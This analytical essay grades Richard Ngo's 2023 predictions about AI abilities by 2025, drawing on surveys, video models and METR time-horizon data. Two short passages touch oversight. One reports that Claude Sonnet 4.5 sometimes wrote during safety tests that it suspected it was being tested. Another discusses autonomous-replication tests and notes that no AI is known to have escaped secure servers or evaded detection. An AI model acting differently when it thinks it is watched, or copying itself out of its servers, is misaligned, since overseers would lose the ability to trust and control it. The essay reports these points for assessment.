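That seems likely. The researchers reported that 16% of "AI users" had a sexual conversation with a simulated companion at least weekly, although it is unclear whether this group includes people who only looked at AI images. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* surveyed 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 and found that 15% of those in a relationship regularly interacted with a romantic chatbot, and another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one. So 33% to 43% of those who had tried one were regular users, and "regularly" is a stricter standard than "multiple". That survey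 came after the deadline and covered only young adults, so it is a rough guide to how many people return.

For emotional attachment, the closest match is a November 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults by Verasight, a polling company. Its report, *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, found that 6.4% had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with one, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Verasight called such attachment "vanishingly rare", but the figure is more than six times Ngo's threshold of 1% of adults. Verasight did not ask whether the connection was strong. To reach the threshold, about one in six of those who reported a connection would need to have had a strong one, or just under a third if the true share was at the bottom of the margin of error.

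Poll results vary widely with the question and the sample. The Independent reported a survey by a counselling firm, Vantage Point, in which 28% of respondents described a relationship with AI as "intimate or romantic". The firm offered a list of possible relationships, including friend, colleague and therapist. Its figure is over four times Verasight's, so neither is a precise estimate, but both are far above 1%.

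### Five-minute films

Ngo did not say how much people could help. Read literally, his prediction requires the neural network to produce the film itself, not just clips that someone assembles. In 2025, Google's Veo 3, one of the leading video models, made eight-second clips, so a five-minute film would take about 38 of them. Someone usually had to plan the scenes, keep the characters looking the same, throw out bad clips and edit the rest together.

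With that help, people made films much longer than Ngo's limit. Jacob Adler's *Total Pixel Space*, which won the top prize at the AI company Runway's 2025 film festival, is more than nine minutes long. It is an essay film in which a narrator connects many separate images. Adler created the structure himself, and this format requires less consistency from the AI than a story with recurring characters.

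The best evidence about films made without such help is Cotra's August 2026 check on her easier video task, which was to make a four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt. In *Hurtling through 2026*, she wrote that several startups seemed to offer exactly this, but when she asked AI models to find the best specific examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. If clear four-minute examples were still hard to find eight months after Ngo's deadline, 2025 systems probably could not make five-minute ones. Her test was stricter in one respect, since Ngo did not limit the prompt to a paragraph.

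### The other six predictions

**Situational awareness.** By the end of 2025, leading models could explain that they were neural networks and how they acted through software tools. During safety tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it thought someone was testing it. This is enough to meet the prediction on the lenient reading. But a model can repeat facts about neural networks from its training data without applying them to its own situation, and people disagree about what evidence would show which it is doing. The term "human-level" is also unclear here, because no human needs knowledge of being a neural network.

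**Planning.** Ngo's McKinsey comparison is impractical, but a smaller study could sample companies from many industries and compare the AI with the same few people in each. Without such a study, we can't tell whether the prediction came true, even on the lenient reading.

**Apps.** In 2025, services such as Replit and Lovable could turn a written description into a simple web app and put it online. Users typically still asked for changes and decided when to publish, so it is debatable whether this was fully autonomous. The prediction is fairly easy to satisfy because Ngo excluded the most complex apps.

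Coding benchmarks are less informative here. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a best score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, below the 85% the project had predicted. But that test involves fixing problems in existing software, and an AI can build a small new app even if it can't repair every fault in a large old one.

**Stories and books.** In 2023 Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, won a second prize in a Chinese science fiction contest with a short story that an AI generated from dozens of prompts. Ngo did not say how prestigious the award had to be, so on a lenient reading the story satisfies the half of the prediction about stories. A stricter judge could object that a human prompted the AI or that the prize was minor.

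"Publishable" is harder to judge, because almost anyone can self-publish a 50,000-word book but traditional publishers accept very few manuscripts. A commenter on *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) suggested a contest to help with this. Each entrant would submit a fully automated system, the organisers would run it with at least $1,000 of computing, and the novels would go on sale to see how readers responded.

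**Replication tests.** OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card that the versions of GPT-4 ARC tested were ineffective at replicating autonomously. For Ngo to be right, a later model had to pass the same tests by the end of 2025. Later models were much more capable, so some might well have passed, but a good score on newer tests would not show this directly. No AI is known to have copied itself out of secure servers or avoided detection by the deadline, which fits the other half of the prediction.

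**Emergent cooperation.** In 2025 the nonprofit Sage ran a public experiment called the AI Village, in which several AI models shared a group chat and worked towards goals such as raising money for charity. The models divided up tasks and exchanged information. This resembles what Ngo described, although the organisers set up the chat and told the models to pursue a common goal. The literal prediction also requires that the AIs had no multi-agent training, which outsiders can't check because developers publish too little about their training.

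## Testing the framework behind the list

Ngo's framework implies that AI will master short tasks before long ones. The four human advantages on his list are a rough test of that order. A guess he made in the comments about how fast t would grow allows a test of the pace.

### The four human advantages

All four advantages lasted until the end of 2025.

No known AI-written novel rivalled the best human novels by then. In January 2024, the novelist Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's leading literary awards, for a book she wrote herself except for about 5%, which she said came word for word from ChatGPT.

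AI could not robustly carry out plans over several days either. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon in the table METR (2026) published in January 2026, at 320 minutes on software tasks with 50% success. The 95% confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so even the upper end was less than two eight-hour working days. METR added GPT-5.2, another 2025 model, a few days later, so the true maximum for the year may be a little higher. But "robustly" implies a success rate well above 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. At that ratio, Opus 4.5 would be 80% reliable only on tasks of about an hour.

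This advantage shrank in 2026. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

At the end of 2025, the best scientists were also still better than AI at making breakthroughs. Ngo had added that neural networks would have proved at least one new theorem by then, and they had. On a generous reading, this happened before he wrote. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, and the method proves that 47 are enough. A stricter reading might require the proof of a stated conjecture. In November 2025 Harmonic's system Aristotle produced a computer-checked proof of an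 easier version of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

According to Cotra's review of her own predictions, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics by August 2026. If Ngo's deadline had been a year later, he would probably have been wrong to list theorems as a human advantage.

Robots were still far behind people at typical manual labour. When the company 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have remote human operators guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned.

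These four correct predictions only weakly support the framework, because someone who expected moderate progress could have made them without any theory about task length. Manual labour does not fit the theory, since folding a basket of laundry takes a person only minutes. The positive predictions also fit it poorly, since AI could probably develop apps and review papers while it still failed at some ten-minute computer tasks. A few exceptions do not refute the framework, and testing it would require many tasks of known length.

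### The pace Ngo guessed

In the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Kokotajlo asked how long it would take AI to act coherently over several days. Ngo called his answer "very haphazard." He took a day to be about 10,000 seconds, started from one-second AGI and guessed that t would grow tenfold every 1.5 years. Four tenfold increases would take six years, so he estimated that AI would be coherent over multiple days in 6 to 7 years, in 2029 or 2030. He added that more careful case studies could probably convince him to double or halve the 1.5 years.

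Growing tenfold in 18 months means doubling about every 5.4 months. About 32 months passed between the post and the end of 2025, which is enough for 1.78 tenfold steps, or growth by a factor of 60. The result depends heavily on where the sum starts:

| Level in May 2023 | End of 2025, if tenfold growth takes 3 years | If it takes 1.5 years (Ngo's guess) | If it takes 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 8 seconds | 1 minute | 1 hour |
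| 1 minute | 8 minutes | 1 hour | 60 hours |

Ngo's description of the systems of 2023 allows a starting point of either one second or one minute. At his own pace, reaching one hour would take 5.3 years from one second and 2.7 years from one minute, so his remark that one-hour AGI was a couple of years away fits the one-minute start. His answer about multi-day plans started from one second instead. Starting from one minute would have put three eight-hour working days less than five years away.

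Because both the starting point and the growth rate are uncertain, almost any result between 8 seconds and 60 hours would fit what Ngo wrote. The growth rate is more useful to test because it does not depend on the starting point.

### Kokotajlo's rival forecast

Kokotajlo expected growth to start slowly and then accelerate. His table of yearly values listed 25 seconds for 2025 under Ngo's view and 100 seconds under his own. His own figure for 2026 was 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, and he expected a runaway takeoff in 2027.

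He gave two reasons. He thought an AI that was really good at all 2,000-second tasks would need only a bit more scaling and tuning to generalise to much longer ones. He also thought it could do much of the work of AI research, so the next step would come sooner and speed up the one after it.

The first reason came from a disagreement about training. Kokotajlo thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on longer ones. By his account, Cotra and others expected AI to need a lot of training on long tasks. He estimated that training AGI would take about 10²⁹ calculations and put their estimate at about 10³⁶, ten million times as many.

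Kokotajlo admitted that the two forecasts would not diverge strongly until it was "pretty much too late". His numbers were for AI that can do "pretty much all" relevant intellectual tasks of a given length, a stricter standard than Ngo's, which required only most. Kokotajlo later said his forecast seemed to be "holding up pretty well", because time horizons had been growing and the trend was plausibly faster than exponential.

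### What METR measured

Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with proposing human working time as a measure of AI ability. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people seconds. One of the longest was to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, which took eight hours.

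The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and took an average of the successful times. For the rest, they estimated the times. Then each AI tried each task about eight times, and they fitted a curve to its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is 0 and p is 50%, so h is the AI's 50% time horizon.

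In March 2025 METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It re-estimated them in January 2026 using 228 tasks and found faster recent growth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements again in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

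| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's guess | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| METR, 2019 to early 2025 | 6.8 months | 23 months |
| METR, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| METR, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 10 months |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 12 months |

Ngo's guess about the growth rate was good. METR's January table gives 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That is about a 91-fold increase in 32 months, compared with about 60-fold at Ngo's rate. His guess for multi-day work was too slow. If a working week is the right figure for GPT-6 Astra, AI reached several-day software tasks at 50% success about three years before he expected.

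Kokotajlo was right that growth would speed up, but it is less clear that it keeps speeding up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. The doubling time of 3.6 months in the latest update is longer than the 2.9 months METR had estimated for models since 2024. This looks more like one shift to a faster steady rate than continuous acceleration, although METR changed its tasks between the two estimates. Growth from Opus 4.5's time horizon to a 40-hour week is about 7.5 times in roughly a year. Over the same period, Ngo's rate would give 4.6 times and Kokotajlo's table 20 times.

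The steady rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, took up a sizeable share of the computing budget. The November figure shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

Kokotajlo's second mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI research, has better support. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this was five months ahead of their 2025 scenario, AI 2027. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, the year Kokotajlo's old table gave for the takeoff. Outsiders cannot check much of this.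 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

### Why a time horizon is not t-AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose one month as the target for their extrapolation partly because of Ngo's claim that a one-month AGI would beat people at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They counted a month as 167 working hours and found that the trend would reach that length between mid-2028 and mid-2031. But they warned that this would be a one-month horizon on software tasks, not a one-month AGI.

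A t-AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while METR's suite covers a few technical fields and contains only tasks a program can score. Its 50% threshold also hides variation between tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

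The human comparison is also less demanding than it sounds, because METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task. When METR timed people fixing problems in its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore match only about an hour of work by someone who knows the job.

However, METR's method makes AI look worse in one respect, because it averages only the successful human attempts. On the longer tasks, professionals succeeded in just 286 of 558 attempts, close to the 50% success rate used to measure AI horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failed attempts raises AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

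AI agents' results at AI companies suggest that their time horizons are much shorter on everyday work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That is near the 50% threshold, but the tasks take only a small fraction of a working week. Results also varied with the kind of work, and the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models.

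*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the companies' horizons as about 16 and nine minutes, respectively. METR did not measure those models directly, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even a gap a third as large would be too big to ignore, and it would put AI much closer to Ngo's one-hour level than to one week.

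### Does length measure difficulty?

Within METR's suite, task length predicts difficulty well. A straight line fitted to average success rates against the logarithm of human completion time explains 83% of the variation. This is the clearest evidence for Ngo's ordering, but it has weaknesses.

In October 2026, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of this curve from the data, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted AI successes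 on tasks left out of the fitting better than a METR-style model did, on all twelve measures.

This affects the comparison with Ngo's guess. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat stretch and later models passed through it, so some of the 91-fold growth was easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially. They add that the relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for tasks longer than those METR has now, and that human time may not be the best measure for robots.

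Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time had little correlation with AI success at understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. These findings matter more for Ngo than any doubt about METR's curve, because he meant his framework to cover most cognitive work.

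The longest horizons are the least certain. The Decoder reported that METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR (2026) checked its own assumptions, it found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The growth rate is less sensitive to the choice of method. ErnestScribbler varied the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

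### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes objected that a month spent building new concepts, as he had done for a lidar unlike anything on the internet, is much harder for AI than a month spent reading. He argued that a model can't replace that work by reading more text in its prompt, because a network can do things with knowledge stored in its weights that it can't do with knowledge in a prompt. As an example, he wrote that no prompt would turn GPT-2 into GPT-3.

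Byrnes preferred a measure adapted from Cal Newport, who asks how long it would take to train a bright recent graduate to do a task. Byrnes replaced the graduate with a person who has read the entire internet. On this view, coding assistants did well because most coding resembles something already online. He predicted that assistants "current and future" could not do programming tasks that would take such a person weeks to puzzle out.

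Ngo objected that an untrained graduate could do many things that AI could not, such as finishing a long video game or spending a month planning an event. He also thought it unfair to quiz an AI on the exact questions an expert had been studying. Byrnes then proposed letting the physicist Ed Witten choose a string theory question that no AI could answer, since choosing what to explore is an important human ability. Ngo answered that an AI could also pose a question that no human could answer in one second, since his framework limits only the human's time.

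Byrnes was right that tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. His stronger claim, that language models will never do this kind of original work, looks doubtful after 2026. AI agents have now repeatedly found answers to open mathematical questions, which by definition were not on the internet.

AI still did worse on tasks where people had to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) described two such tests from the November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

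Checkability explains this pattern better than length or novelty does. A computer can check even a new proof, so developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on such problems. A good research direction may take an expert only minutes to suggest but years to confirm.

Ngo replied to Byrnes that AI would master different one-month tasks closer together in time than people expect, and this is still unresolved. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, but it has found similar exponential trends in the other fields it has studied. If every field improves tenfold a year, a field a hundred times behind the leader will reach the leader's current level in two years, which would support Ngo's claim. Naam's figures are evidence against it, because OpenAI's horizon on its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026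 than METR's trend implies.
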